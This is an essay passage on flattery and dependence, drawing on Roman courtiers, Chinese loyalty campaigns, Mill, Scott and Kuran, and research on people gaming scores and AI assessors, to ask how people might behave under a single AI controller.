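The political scientist Xavier Márquez calls this process flattery inflation, a term he found in Aloys Winterling's biography of the emperor Caligula. *Flattery Inflation* (2011) explains how it worked among the 600 or so senators of the early Roman Empire. The emperor had far more soldiers and money than any senator, but in principle he was only the first citizen among them. Each senator could gain by showing special loyalty. Friends and clients called on a great man in the morning, and the number of callers showed his importance. No senator dared to stay away from the emperor's house, so hundreds jostled there every morning, pretending to be his friends. Any senator could also propose an extraordinary new honour for the emperor, and the others could not safely vote against it.

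The senators lost by this as a group, since the more they praised the emperor, the lower their own standing was beside his. The emperor lost too, because he could no longer tell supporters from liars. Tiberius apparently detested flattery. He banned the senate from voting him certain honours and moved to Capri, but neither had much effect. Caligula eventually did the opposite and held the senators to their words, making them worship him when they said he was like a god.

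Competition also helps to explain why the praise becomes so absurd. *Flattery inflation* (Farrell, 2025) applies Márquez's later work to a meeting of Donald Trump's cabinet at which the envoy Steve Witkoff called the president the finest candidate in the history of the Nobel Peace Prize. On this account, ridiculous praise is useful to the flatterer as evidence of loyalty, because it embarrasses him in front of everybody else and only someone who has staked his career on the leader would accept that embarrassment. This explains courtiers well, but a presidential envoy is not a dependant in the relevant sense. He could resign and live comfortably, which makes him more like the ambitious salesman than the wife.

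Rulers may also prefer people whose characters were already bad, so it is unclear whether flattery damages courtiers' characters. In *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), Márquez discusses a mathematical model by Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel. They assume that repeating a barefaced lie is unpleasant for people with some integrity, but easier for people who adore the leader and for people with no scruples. A dictator can use both kinds, the second especially in his secret police. A cult of the leader would then work as a recruitment test, and the palace would be full of sycophants even if life there had changed nobody. Márquez doubts that Stalin needed such a test, since his colleagues' conduct in the 1920s and 1930s had already shown him how ruthless they were. Even so, servility at court is weak evidence for step 5 unless somebody knows what the courtiers were like beforehand.

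### Who praises the leader in China

The best measurements of competitive praise come from Victor Shih's 2008 paper on China, *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty*, which examines the campaign for the "Three Represents", the party leader Jiang Zemin's doctrine about whom the Communist Party represented. Provincial leaders control their province's official newspaper, so the number of articles that mention the doctrine indicates how keen they were to please Jiang. According to Zeng, in *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China*, Shih compared 22 provinces between 2000 and 2004, allowing for their wealth, their reliance on central funds and their leaders' experience in propaganda work. Provinces under Jiang's protégés echoed the doctrine more than others. Shih's explanation was that colleagues despise a public groveller, and rival factions will not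 take him in if his patron falls. Because grovelling carried these risks, Jiang could use the campaign to check who was really loyal.

Zeng repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2012, almost all of it under Hu Jintao's leadership, and found the reverse. Newspapers in provinces run by Hu's followers published fewer articles on his main doctrine than newspapers elsewhere. Zeng puts the difference at 22.6%, but he scored each province in standard deviations from that year's average, so the true percentage may be smaller. He suggests that established followers had better ways to show loyalty, such as voting with their patron or protecting his family's businesses, while outsiders had few other ways to get noticed. Timing may also have mattered, since Jiang launched his campaign near the end of his term, when an outsider had little to gain from him, and Hu launched his near the beginning.

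The two studies disagree about who flatters most, but in both the amount of praise varies with what an official stands to gain. That supports the first half of the character argument, at least for people whose careers depend on one man. It gives less support to step 4, the claim that pleasing crowds out competence. In a master's thesis on officials under Xi Jinping, Liu found that experts with weak political connections used more phrases extolling Xi, but their areas also produced more high-tech patents and used government money more efficiently, so these officials apparently flattered and did their jobs well.

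Flattery can also misfire, so b in the inequality can be negative. Before the party congress of 2022, the city of Nanning gave out free copies of a pocket-sized book of Xi's sayings and held readings from it. This reminded many people of Mao Zedong's cult, and the South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party congress* suggested that such eagerness might not help the officials responsible.

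These findings concern very few people. Zeng classified provinces by the connections of their party secretaries and governors, about sixty people at any one time in a country of well over a billion. Rome had 600 senators in an empire of tens of millions. The Chinese public seems to have cared much less than the officials did. In November 2002, after months of official praise for the Three Represents, the Taipei Times (2002) reported from China that "not many people were listening". Most of the evidence for flattery inflation therefore shows servility among people near power, and it would be a mistake to infer a population's character from its newspapers.

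### When everyone has to join in

Mao's China in the late 1960s is the main exception. Márquez's *The Mao Cult* draws on the historian Daniel Leese to describe how praise of Mao spread from party officials to the army and then to nearly everybody. Printers produced more than a billion copies of the *Little Red Book* of his quotations between 1966 and 1969. People danced "loyalty dances", even in regions with no custom of public dancing, and it was dangerous for the old or clumsy to refuse. Farmers sent Mao pigs with the character for "loyalty" shaved into their coats. When Mao passed on a gift of mangoes to some workers in 1968, a Beijing textile factory put one on an altar. It began to rot, so the factory's committee boiled it and every worker drank a spoonful of the water.

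Mao could not have noticed one dancer or one spoonful in a country of that size, but other people could. Young militants known as Red Guards set up inspection posts in the street and tested passers-by on his works, and anyone who could not produce a suitable quotation risked a beating. The local official in the housing example had only 500 people to watch, whereas here almost anyone might be watching almost anyone, so p was high for the whole population. V included staying out of prison. Party leaders, and occasionally Mao himself, tried to curb the new rituals. Their failure suggests that mass flattery can continue without the ruler wanting it, if people have reason to fear each other.

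Márquez thinks some of those who took part were truly devoted to Mao but most were not. His main evidence is that the same phrases, such as "the reddest red sun in our hearts", recur across thousands of texts, which suggests that people were learning a code. When Mao died in 1976, there was little spontaneous public grief. So a mass of people can behave as servilely as any courtier, for at least a few years, and many of them apparently come out no fonder of the ruler. It is harder to know how else it affected them.

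### Dependants who have each other

Dependants gain from being numerous because they can combine against whoever controls them, an advantage Mill thought wives lacked. In the first chapter of *The Subjection of Women*, he argued that a wife lives closer to her husband than to other wives, has "no means of combining" with them against him, and has very strong reasons to seek his favour. He observed that governments bribe or frighten the leaders of the opposition in ordinary political struggles, whereas every wife lives with both bribery and intimidation all the time.

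Mill's own examples show that "no means" is too strong. A few pages later he reported that thousands of women had petitioned Parliament for the vote, that women in England ran a large society for the same purpose, and that American women held regular conventions. Wives could combine in politics, but they could not easily help each other at home, where the law put even a woman who had proved her husband's violence back under his power.

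Mill also noticed that an absolute monarchy benefits only the king, and perhaps his heir, and humiliates everyone else. By contrast, every man in England, down to the poorest labourer, had a husband's power or expected to have it. Mill used this difference to explain why marriage had outlasted other tyrannies. The same reasoning suggests that people who depend on one ruler, or on a few company owners, should find it easier to unite than wives did, because fewer of their neighbours profit from the arrangement.

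The political scientist James Scott argued that company can also protect people's minds. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the "public transcript", what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. A tenant might thank his landlord for a loan, hat in hand, then call him a thief that evening and mimic his walk for friends, who laugh because they have all thanked him too. People who defer in this way know that they are performing. *Thought Provokers* quotes Scott on the rare political moments when somebody speaks the hidden transcript "directly and publicly in the teeth of power".

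If Scott is right, step 5 often fails. The tenant has bowed for thirty years and still thinks the landlord is a thief. He may suffer from bowing. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) describes Scott's subject as the indignity that power imposes on the powerless, but indignity is a different harm from corruption. Scott also thought that hiding one's opinions was very common. In The Conversation's *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, he gives the example of politeness. People say nice things all day that misrepresent their opinions, and reveal themselves only gradually to those they trust. Most people do this without ruining their character, so pretence alone is not enough to ruin it.

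Scott allowed that people might really come to accept the official account if a ruler isolated them from each other and watched them constantly. The wife Mill describes is quite close to this case, which may be why he and Wollstonecraft were so worried about wives' minds. But Victorian wives were not completely isolated. They had sisters, mothers and friends, and no doubt told them things about their husbands that they would not say in front of the men.

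The economist Timur Kuran gave a less comforting account in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Scott's tenants hide their opinions from the landlord, but the people Kuran describes also hide theirs from each other, so when a crowd applauds, none of them can tell who means it.

This can leave a large population almost as isolated as a houseful of wives. Suppose a housing official expects a birthday present from each of ten tenants. All ten resent it, but each will refuse only if enough others refuse first. The boldest needs no others, the next needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. The first refuses, so the second does too, and soon nobody gives him anything. Now suppose the second tenant is slightly more timid and needs two others instead of one.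 Then only the first refuses, and the other nine bring presents. The tenants' feelings are almost the same in both cases, but in the second the official appears popular. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including participants.

Competition among flatterers makes this problem worse. *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality* points out that sharing your real views is dangerous when other people can show their commitment to a dictator by denouncing you. A mass of dependants therefore has the protection Scott described only if its members trust each other, and a ruler can destroy much of that trust by rewarding informers.

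### Whether the performance becomes the character

Scott and Kuran give good reasons to doubt that flatterers lose their judgment, but they don't show that flatterers avoid becoming sly, which was the other half of Wollstonecraft's complaint. Someone who praises an official to his face and mocks him later is practising the cunning she described. It is hardly a vice for a tenant to lie to an official to keep a roof over his children. It would become one if the habit spread, so that he also flattered his friends and deceived his wife. Neither Scott's theory nor Kuran's predicts whether the habit will spread.

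Kuran also thought that falsification could damage judgment in another way. People learn much of what they know from what others say openly. If nobody criticises the ruler in public, children may grow up without hearing the criticisms, and eventually fail to think of them. A whole population could then lose its judgment even though the first generation of flatterers knew what it really thought.

Experiments suggest that it can change the performer too. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who had lied for $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those who had lied for $20 and −0.45 for those who had told no lie. The usual explanation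 is that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, but someone who has lied for $1 feels uncomfortable and decides the tasks were not so bad.

If that is correct, it's awkward for the character argument. People who flatter a ruler to keep their food and medicine have a strong reason to lie, so they should be the least likely to come to believe what they say. A wife who flatters her husband over small things would be more likely to believe her own flattery than the subject of a terrible despot.

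More recent work casts doubt on the explanation. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested a related experiment on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to decline, and others did so with little choice. The theory predicts that the first group would change their minds more, but the researchers found no significant difference. Both groups did move towards the opinion in their essay, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. This fits Wollstonecraft's argument better than the original result did, since it suggests that arguing for something one doesn't believe can shift one's opinion even under instruction.

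Dianne Tice's *Self-Concept Change and Self-Presentation* (1992) comes closer to character because it deals with how people see themselves. Tice asked students to act as if they had a particular trait, such as being outgoing, either in front of someone who knew who they were or anonymously. Those who performed publicly were more inclined afterwards to see themselves as having the trait, and the effect was stronger if they expected to meet their audience again.

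A wife who flatters her husband performs for someone who knows her and whom she sees every day. A tenant does the same with a local official, though less often. A subject who types a compliment to the ruler into a form that she expects nobody to read has no such audience. Tice's results therefore suggest that being one of many dependants protects character in two ways, because people have less reason to flatter a distant ruler and the flattery they do produce is less likely to change them.

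All of these experiments are short. Writing an essay or spending an hour in a laboratory may shift an answer on a questionnaire, but twenty years of marriage might change a wife much more, or might give her time to learn to keep her performance separate from herself. Some Chinese people recited Mao's phrases for years and then did not grieve for him, which is some evidence that people can learn this. It seems reasonable to expect long public performance to shift beliefs somewhat, mostly in people who perform often, before the same person, and with nobody to laugh about it with afterwards. These conditions fit a wife much better than they fit most of a ruler's subjects.

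### Leaving

A woman in Mill's England had some choice of master before she married, because she could refuse a suitor. Mill thought this was little choice, since society left women so few other ways to live. He also pointed out that if a woman's whole life depends on getting a good master, it would follow that she should be able to keep changing masters until she finds one, though he declined to say whether the law ought to allow it. If she outlived her husband, the law let her own property again.

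The subjects of a single AI controller may have none of these chances. They don't choose the controller. If it rules one country, they can leave only if another will admit them, and if it rules everywhere, they can't leave. A human ruler eventually dies, though his successor may inherit the system. A state or a company can outlast everyone who depends on it, and so might an AI system.

Exit matters because it reduces what is at stake. In the example of the official with the flats, if the woman can get a flat elsewhere that is worth 900 to her instead of 1,000, his favour is worth only 100. The return on charming him falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, which is less than the effort of 20. He is as vain as before, but she no longer has a reason to ask about his grandchildren. This works only if she doesn't have to charm somebody else to get the other flat.

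People can therefore be free to leave any official but not the ruler. If ten officials in a town can each grant a flat, and applicants may go to any of them, most of the everyday reasons for flattery disappear, because no official within reach is worth pleasing. The ruler, whom they can't reach, still dominates them as much as before, since he can take away everybody's home.

People who can't choose their master even have one less reason to ingratiate themselves with him. A girl had to win a husband before she could depend on him, and Wollstonecraft and Mill blamed much of the damage to her character on the years she spent preparing to do so. Someone born under a controller who already rules everybody doesn't need to attract him.

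## A controller who does not respond to flattery

If the favour is large enough, flattery can be worth trying on a ruler who will probably never notice it, but not on one whom it does not move. An AI system might read every word its subjects write (p = 1) and control each person's food, home and medicine (V = 1,000,000), but if flattery does not move it (b = 0), a compliment would not be worth even an effort of 0.01. The people would depend on the system completely but have no reason to charm it.

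### Pandering to a friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks people would flatter such a system anyway. He is writing about superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than people at almost everything. Many of those who worry about it hope to make it friendly. Sparrow cites a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky the machines might keep us as pets, and replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He uses Pettit's theory of freedom to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, because it could interfere with them at will and they could never overthrow it.

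Sparrow adds that people would have "a strong incentive to pander to" the AI. Dogs and cats try to please their owners so that they will be fed, and humanity might try to please an AI to reduce the chance that it turned against us. He thinks many women and many employees will recognise this position, since they have had to guess at the wishes of someone who could make trouble for them on a whim.

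The claim about domination and the claim about pandering need different support. Domination requires only that the AI could interfere, and Sparrow says explicitly that the AI's motives make no difference. Pandering makes sense only if the AI treats people better when they please it. A dog begs from its owner because the owner sometimes gives in, but it has no reason to beg from an automatic feeder that gives it the same dinner at the same time however the dog behaves.

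Sparrow considers an AI that wants from the start to serve people's interests and never wants to change its own motives. He argues that people would still be dominated, and on his definition he is right. But pandering to this AI would be useless, because nothing anyone said could make it more or less likely to act against their interests.

People can still pander to an AI that does not respond to flattery if they mistakenly believe it might, because they act on the value of b that they expect. Suppose a woman thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the AI is as responsive as the husband in the school fees example, and that otherwise it does not respond at all. The b she expects is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the AI reads everything she writes and controls goods worth 100,000 to her, praise has an expected return of 1 × 0.002 × 100,000 = 200 for an effort of 20, so it is reasonable for her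 to flatter the AI even though it does not respond.

Experience would usually correct her. If she praises the system in March and not in April and gets the same food in both months, she will begin to suspect that praise does nothing, and she can compare notes with her neighbours. The mistake in Sparrow's case is harder to correct because it concerns a disaster that has not happened. Someone who has flattered the AI every day and is still alive can't tell whether the flattery helped, so the habit could last for generations.

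His case is also weaker if the AI would turn against either everybody or nobody, because one person's flattery would then make almost no difference, and each person would do best to leave it to others. People would have more reason to flatter the AI if it treated them individually, or if frightened neighbours punished anyone who held back, as the Red Guards did in Mao's China.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that if people should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want God to exist either, since God could also interfere in their lives and they could not overthrow him. Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God. Anyone who would like there to be a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

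Luck imagines two futures in which technology has made humanity so decadent that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. He thinks the second future is plainly better, though people in it are dominated. He concludes that they should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to do so. He also cites parents, who have much unchecked power over their children and arguably should.

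This is a fair answer to the claim that domination by a good AI would be bad overall. Luck accepts that it leaves the domination in place, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of power. But he doesn't discuss pandering or how domination might affect people's characters.

His comparison with God is still useful here, because a God who knows every thought cannot be fooled by feigned love, and a perfectly good one would not prefer a flatterer to an honest critic. Many believers praise God without expecting to gain by it, so they are not ingratiating themselves. Others do hope to gain, which again shows that whether people flatter depends heavily on what they believe about the power over them. The comparison with parents is less reassuring, because children regularly try to charm their parents and often succeed.

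### What else might move the controller

A controller that ignores praise may still respond to something else. It might:

- reward people who agree with it, though it dislikes compliments
- reward a measured score
- reward real ability
- provide for everyone, whatever they do.

People gain nothing by flattering any of these controllers. If a controller gives everyone the same whatever they do, they gain nothing by any other conduct either, and the danger is the passivity that worried Mill. In the other cases, people still have good reason to shape themselves to suit the controller, and some ways of doing so are much worse for them than others.

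### Rewarding agreement

Many managers say they can't stand flatterers but promote people who share their opinions. Vanity could explain this, but *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, by the economist Canice Prendergast (1993), offers an explanation that applies even to managers without vanity.

Suppose a manager needs to know how many beds a new hospital should have, and she has a rough estimate. An analyst could get closer to the right number with several weeks of work, but she cannot watch him do it, and nobody will ever find out the right number. She can only compare his answer with her estimate and pay him more the closer they are. This is sensible as long as he doesn't know her estimate. Her estimate is probably near the right number, so his best chance of landing close to it is to work out the right number himself.

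Then he hears her say over lunch that she expects about 140 beds. His survey says 100. If his bonus is 1,000, less 10 for every bed by which his report differs from her estimate, he will earn 600 by reporting 100 and 1,000 by reporting 140. He reports 140. The next time she wants a number, he skips the survey and goes to lunch to hear her estimate. The manager is paying him to correct her opinion, but he only repeats it to her.

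Prendergast concluded that workers' wish to conform can come from the firm's need to make them work, and that a firm may do better to give up performance pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagreed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a suitably designed contract can in theory secure both hard work and an honest report.

Another objection is that real managers don't behave like the one in Prendergast's model, who ought to hide her opinion until the last moment. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Why Yes Men* that bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions very clear. He suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own bosses will think less of them if their staff disagree with them. If he is right, much of the agreement at work is closer to courtly flattery than the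 model implies.

A controlling AI system could reward agreement for Prendergast's reason without having anything like vanity. This would happen if it asked people questions it couldn't reliably answer itself, and trusted them more when they said what it already thought likely. It could keep its opinion secret better than a manager who talks with his staff over lunch, unless people could work out that opinion by asking a similar model the same question at home. A head of government who ruled through AI would find secrecy harder, because everyone would have heard his speeches.

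The yes-man's habits resemble those that Mill and Wollstonecraft disliked in wives. He doesn't need to be charming or pretend to like anybody, but he slyly passes off the manager's guess as his own finding. His judgment also suffers in the way Mill described, because he becomes an expert on his manager's mind and learns nothing about hospitals. He can still think what he likes about everything else. He would have fewer subjects on which he could think freely under a controller that asked for opinions on religion, art and the upbringing of children.

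According to Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations*, firms partly remedy favouritism by making pay depend less on performance and by handing out rewards through bureaucratic procedures, even though these are known to be inefficient. A rule that nobody can change by persuasion has much to recommend it if the alternative is a manager's favour, but it has its own effects on the people who live under it.

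### Rewarding a score

A controller could publish a rule and apply it to everybody. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may change what Jury will see, at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he will make a change that gets him accepted if it costs less than 2.

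Their example is a school that admits children according to the number of books at home, which predicts how well children do. Parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, and they note that it need not be dishonest or against the rules.

Suppose the school wants children from homes that would have at least 100 books anyway, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will spend 1.95 on 39 books to get in, but not 2.00 on 40. If the school asks for 100 books, it will therefore admit families that own only 61. If it asks for 139, a family with 99 books gives up and a family with 100 buys the other 39, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted. But the higher requirement also forces some deserving families to game the rule. A family that owns 110 books, and would have qualified honestly when the school asked for 100, now has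 to buy 29 it doesn't intend to read.

The school could try keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results.

Buying unread books is a nuisance but hardly a corruption of character, because no one has to feign affection and the parents know what they are doing. The worse effect is on how people spend their time. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes gaming, which improves only the measurement, from effort that improves what the measurement is meant to capture. Whether a rule encourages gaming or real improvement depends on how easily people can substitute one for the other.

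Suppose a controller gives out jobs according to a single score, and a woman has ten hours to prepare. An hour of study adds 2 to her skill and 2 to her score. An hour of presentation, such as rewording her application in a style that scores well, adds 3 to her score but nothing to her skill.

| How she spends ten hours | Skill gained | Score gained |
|---|---|---|
| All study | 20 | 20 |
| Half study, half presentation | 10 | 25 |
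| All presentation | 0 | 30 |

She spends all ten hours on presentation and learns nothing. Forty minutes of presentation raises her score as much as an hour of study, and she can use the other 20 minutes to raise it further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when such a swap exists, no rule that always gives a higher score a bigger reward can make her study at all. A bigger prize doesn't help, because it makes presentation more valuable too.

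A second measurement can help. Suppose the controller adds an interview, and an hour of study adds 2 to the interview score as well as to the application score. An hour of polishing the application still adds 3 to the application score alone, and an hour of rehearsing stock answers adds 3 to the interview score alone. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study adds 4 to her total and an hour of either kind of gaming adds 3, so she studies, even though gaming raises each individual score faster. But if the application counts three times as much as the interview, an hour of study adds 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 and an hour of polishing adds 3 × 3 = 9, so she goes back to polishing.

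Repeated assessment can also help, which is a difficulty for the character argument because it expects people to get worse the longer they are dependent. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes work by Harris and others in which real improvement carries over from one assessment to the next and gaming does not. In the example with a single score, an hour of study would then add 2 this year and 2 next year, for a total of 4, while an hour of presentation would add 3 once. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares people who never game with people who never improve over an endless series of tests. The people who never gamed did best in its simulations, but the series was designed to reward improvement.

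A lifetime under a scoring system might therefore make people more skilful, but only if they have to work on their presentation afresh each time. If they can learn once how to impress the system and use the knowledge for years, study loses its advantage. They must also be able to wait for the benefits of study, and someone who will lose her flat this month if her score is too low can't wait until next year. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people who fall just short of the threshold always choose manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, over improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work.

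A trial in Pakistan suggests that the obvious advantage of scores, that they end favouritism, may be smaller than it sounds. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, randomly assigned 234 private schools to one of three ways of setting teachers' pay rises. One group of teachers got a flat 5%. The other two got between 0 and 10%, based on their manager's opinion of them in one group and on their pupils' test results in the other.

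Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by the same amount, 0.09 standard deviations. But teachers whose pay depended on test results spent about five times as much class time on test preparation and yelled more, and their pupils lost some of their love of learning. Teachers whose pay depended on the manager gave more attention to individual pupils' needs.

The character argument implies that teachers with something to gain from their manager's favour should have done worse. Andrabi and Brown found no evidence of favouritism, perhaps because most of these managers cared about teaching and could see who was doing it well. Ratings by the worst fifth of managers had no clear effect. The teachers did give priority to administrative tasks, which their managers probably liked. Still, a pay rise of a few per cent is a small V, and the trial lasted only eighteen months, so it can't show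 what the teachers would have done if the manager had also controlled their homes. It does show that replacing a person's judgment with a score can make conduct worse, even where the person is open to flattery.

An AI controller might avoid some of this by not relying on a score. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that gaming arises because the assessor sees only the results of people's effort. An assessor that could see how people spent every hour could reward the hours of study directly. A controller with enough cameras and microphones might come close to seeing that much, but its subjects would then be on duty all day, which Mill thought was one of the worst things about being a wife.

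### How people behave when an AI is judging them

In the models, people know the rule, but applicants often don't. *When algorithms evaluate people* describes video interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions and an AI system analyses their words, voices and faces. Applicants usually aren't told what the system is looking for, so they have to guess. The best evidence on what they guess comes from *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), a set of twelve studies with 13,342 participants.

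In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Half learned that an AI would assess them and half that a person would. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who expected an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The analytical ratings differed by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations.

People seem to have presented themselves as more analytical to the AI because they thought it preferred analytical qualities. They rated that preference at 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human assessor, and this belief accounted statistically for 0.30 of the 0.41-point difference in how analytical the two groups presented themselves as being. Two further studies tested this explanation by changing the belief. When participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong,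 they described themselves much as they would to a human. When the instructions said it was a mistake to think that algorithms ignore emotion, participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did.

In Study 3, people who described themselves with no assessor averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. On average, then, people adjusted a little for a human and more than twice as much for an AI. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have been accepted when facing an AI but not when facing a human. In exploratory results, people facing an AI also put less emphasis on their creativity, willingness to take risks, effort, and ethical and social concerns.

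The effect also appeared when something was at stake. In Study 4, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities, four of them analytical, in a real application to join a paid research pool. Those to be assessed by an algorithm ranked the analytical qualities higher, though only by about one place for two of the four. Among 278 freelancers applying for a job as an event planner, the average self-rating was 4.41 under AI assessment and 4.02 under human assessment, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In Study 6, the effect was smaller but still present when applicants were told that a human would make the final decision after an AI had screened them.

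These are careful studies, and their main result is hard to doubt. People adapted strategically, but nobody praised the AI or pretended to be fond of it. No rule had been published, so they were shaping themselves to an assessor they had partly imagined. If ten million dependants had the same wrong idea about an AI controller, they might all suppress the same side of themselves without any benefit. Goergen and colleagues wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2026 that candidates' descriptions of themselves were becoming more uniform.

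But a single application is very different from lasting dependence. The participants risked at most a job or a place in a research pool, and most were only describing themselves, not doing anything. Study 3 also gives some reason to think the change was shallow. When people returned at least four days later and faced the other kind of assessor, they changed their descriptions to suit it. People who can present themselves as analytical one day and intuitive a few days later have kept some distance from both descriptions. Years of facing only one assessor could change people more deeply, but nobody has tested that.

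More recent work looks at what people do as well as how they describe themselves. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for twenty photographs, plus a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. Some knew ChatGPT would judge their work, and the others knew a graduate student would. People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). For a given length, their captions were worse, whether humans or an AI graded them. People writing for ChatGPT were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, as measured mainly by whether they pasted text in, but this did not explain the drop in quality.

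They may have thought that a machine would reward bulk, or they may have cared less about disappointing one. The second possibility would count against the idea that a flattery-proof judge is always better for people, because the wish not to let another person down is a decent motive as well as a source of flattery. Either way, organisations have a strong financial reason to use AI judges. Grading all the captions by machine cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while three graduate students charged $6,480.

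Over a longer period, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied volunteers who write open-source software after an AI reviewer was introduced on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. People submitted more changes at first, then fewer and smaller ones, while submissions from automated accounts stayed high. Some volunteers may have been cutting their work into pieces that suited the reviewer, and others may have lost interest once a machine was reading it. Volunteers can stop whenever they like, so this is poor evidence about dependants, who would have to carry on.

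The same difficulty affects research on hiring. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) suggests that the greatest effect of AI evaluation may be on who applies. Someone who dislikes being judged by a machine can look for another employer, but she would have to apply to an AI controller that allocated all the housing in the country.

### Rewarding ability

A controller that rewarded real ability would avoid most of these problems. The best reason to welcome one comes from *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, where Wollstonecraft wrote that men of the middle rank, who had to rise by ability, did so "by the exertions which really improve a rational creature". A young man preparing for a profession kept his eye on some future advantage, and his mind grew stronger because all its efforts were directed to one point, while a young woman had only marriage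 to sharpen her faculties.

Wollstonecraft did not mind that these men worked for a reward, since she thought everyone wanted respect for something. By her standard, an AI controller that pays surgeons well does not corrupt a woman who learns surgery for the money. She will still know how to mend a hip if the controller stops paying her.

It is less clear that the surgeon has the independence Wollstonecraft wanted. An eighteenth-century attorney had many clients, and if one turned against him he could live on fees from the others. The surgeon has one paymaster, the controller, which also decides what counts as ability. If it starts rewarding chess instead of surgery, she must learn chess or lose her pay. Coffee distinguishes civil independence from independence of mind. A controller that rewards merit may preserve or even improve her independence of mind, but she remains as dominated as any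 wife because she lacks civil independence.

Her independence of mind is not entirely safe either. Suppose an engineer discovers that a dam designed by the controlling AI is likely to fail. The controller rewards real ability and would reward her for saying so, but she can't be certain of this. She thinks there is a 95% chance that it will give her something worth 100, and a 5% chance that it will take offence and cut her off, a loss of 10,000. The expected value to her of speaking up is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405, so she keeps quiet unless she cares enough about the people living below the dam to take the risk. The controller's power to ruin her can therefore keep her silent even though it has no vanity and would have thanked her.

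A court that could limit her loss to 1,000 would change the sum to 95 − 50 = 45, giving her a reason to speak. Candour therefore depends on the controller's power as well as its aims. Flattery stops being worthwhile when people know that b is zero, but honest criticism can remain too dangerous while they have any doubt about how the controller will respond.

A controller might also have little use for people's ability. The middle rank rose because others needed attorneys and doctors. If AI systems could do nearly all such work better and more cheaply, a controller would gain little by paying people to be good at it. It might still hold examinations and award prizes because it thought the effort was good for people. Some would enjoy that, but others would notice that nobody needed the skills they were learning.

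## Passivity under a ruler who provides everything

A second argument, about passivity, involves neither intimacy nor flattery. Mill made it about whole nations in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), eight years before *The Subjection of Women*. He argued that people can be worse off for living under a ruler even when they have nothing to gain by pleasing him. He was replying to a common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch could be guaranteed.

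### The good despot

Mill granted his opponents that a despot might make and enforce good laws, appoint the best people, and keep taxes light and fair. He then asked what kind of people would grow up under such a ruler.

Suppose a woman lives beside a river that floods every few winters. If her town decided what to do about it, she might read about embankments and argue for one at a meeting. Under the good despot, competent engineers build an embankment before she has finished reading. Her opinions have no effect on what happens to the river, so next time she doesn't bother to read. Mill expected nearly everyone to do the same, since a person needs "a very unusual taste for intellectual exercise" to take trouble over thoughts that will have no outward effect. After thirty years she knows little about rivers or public money, and has never had to learn which of her neighbours live on the lowest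 ground.

A subject's feelings suffer as well. "The food of feeling is action," Mill wrote, and he thought that even love within a family depends on what people do for each other. He concluded that someone who has nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it. Later in the chapter, he added that a neighbour with whom one never shares a project is "only a rival".

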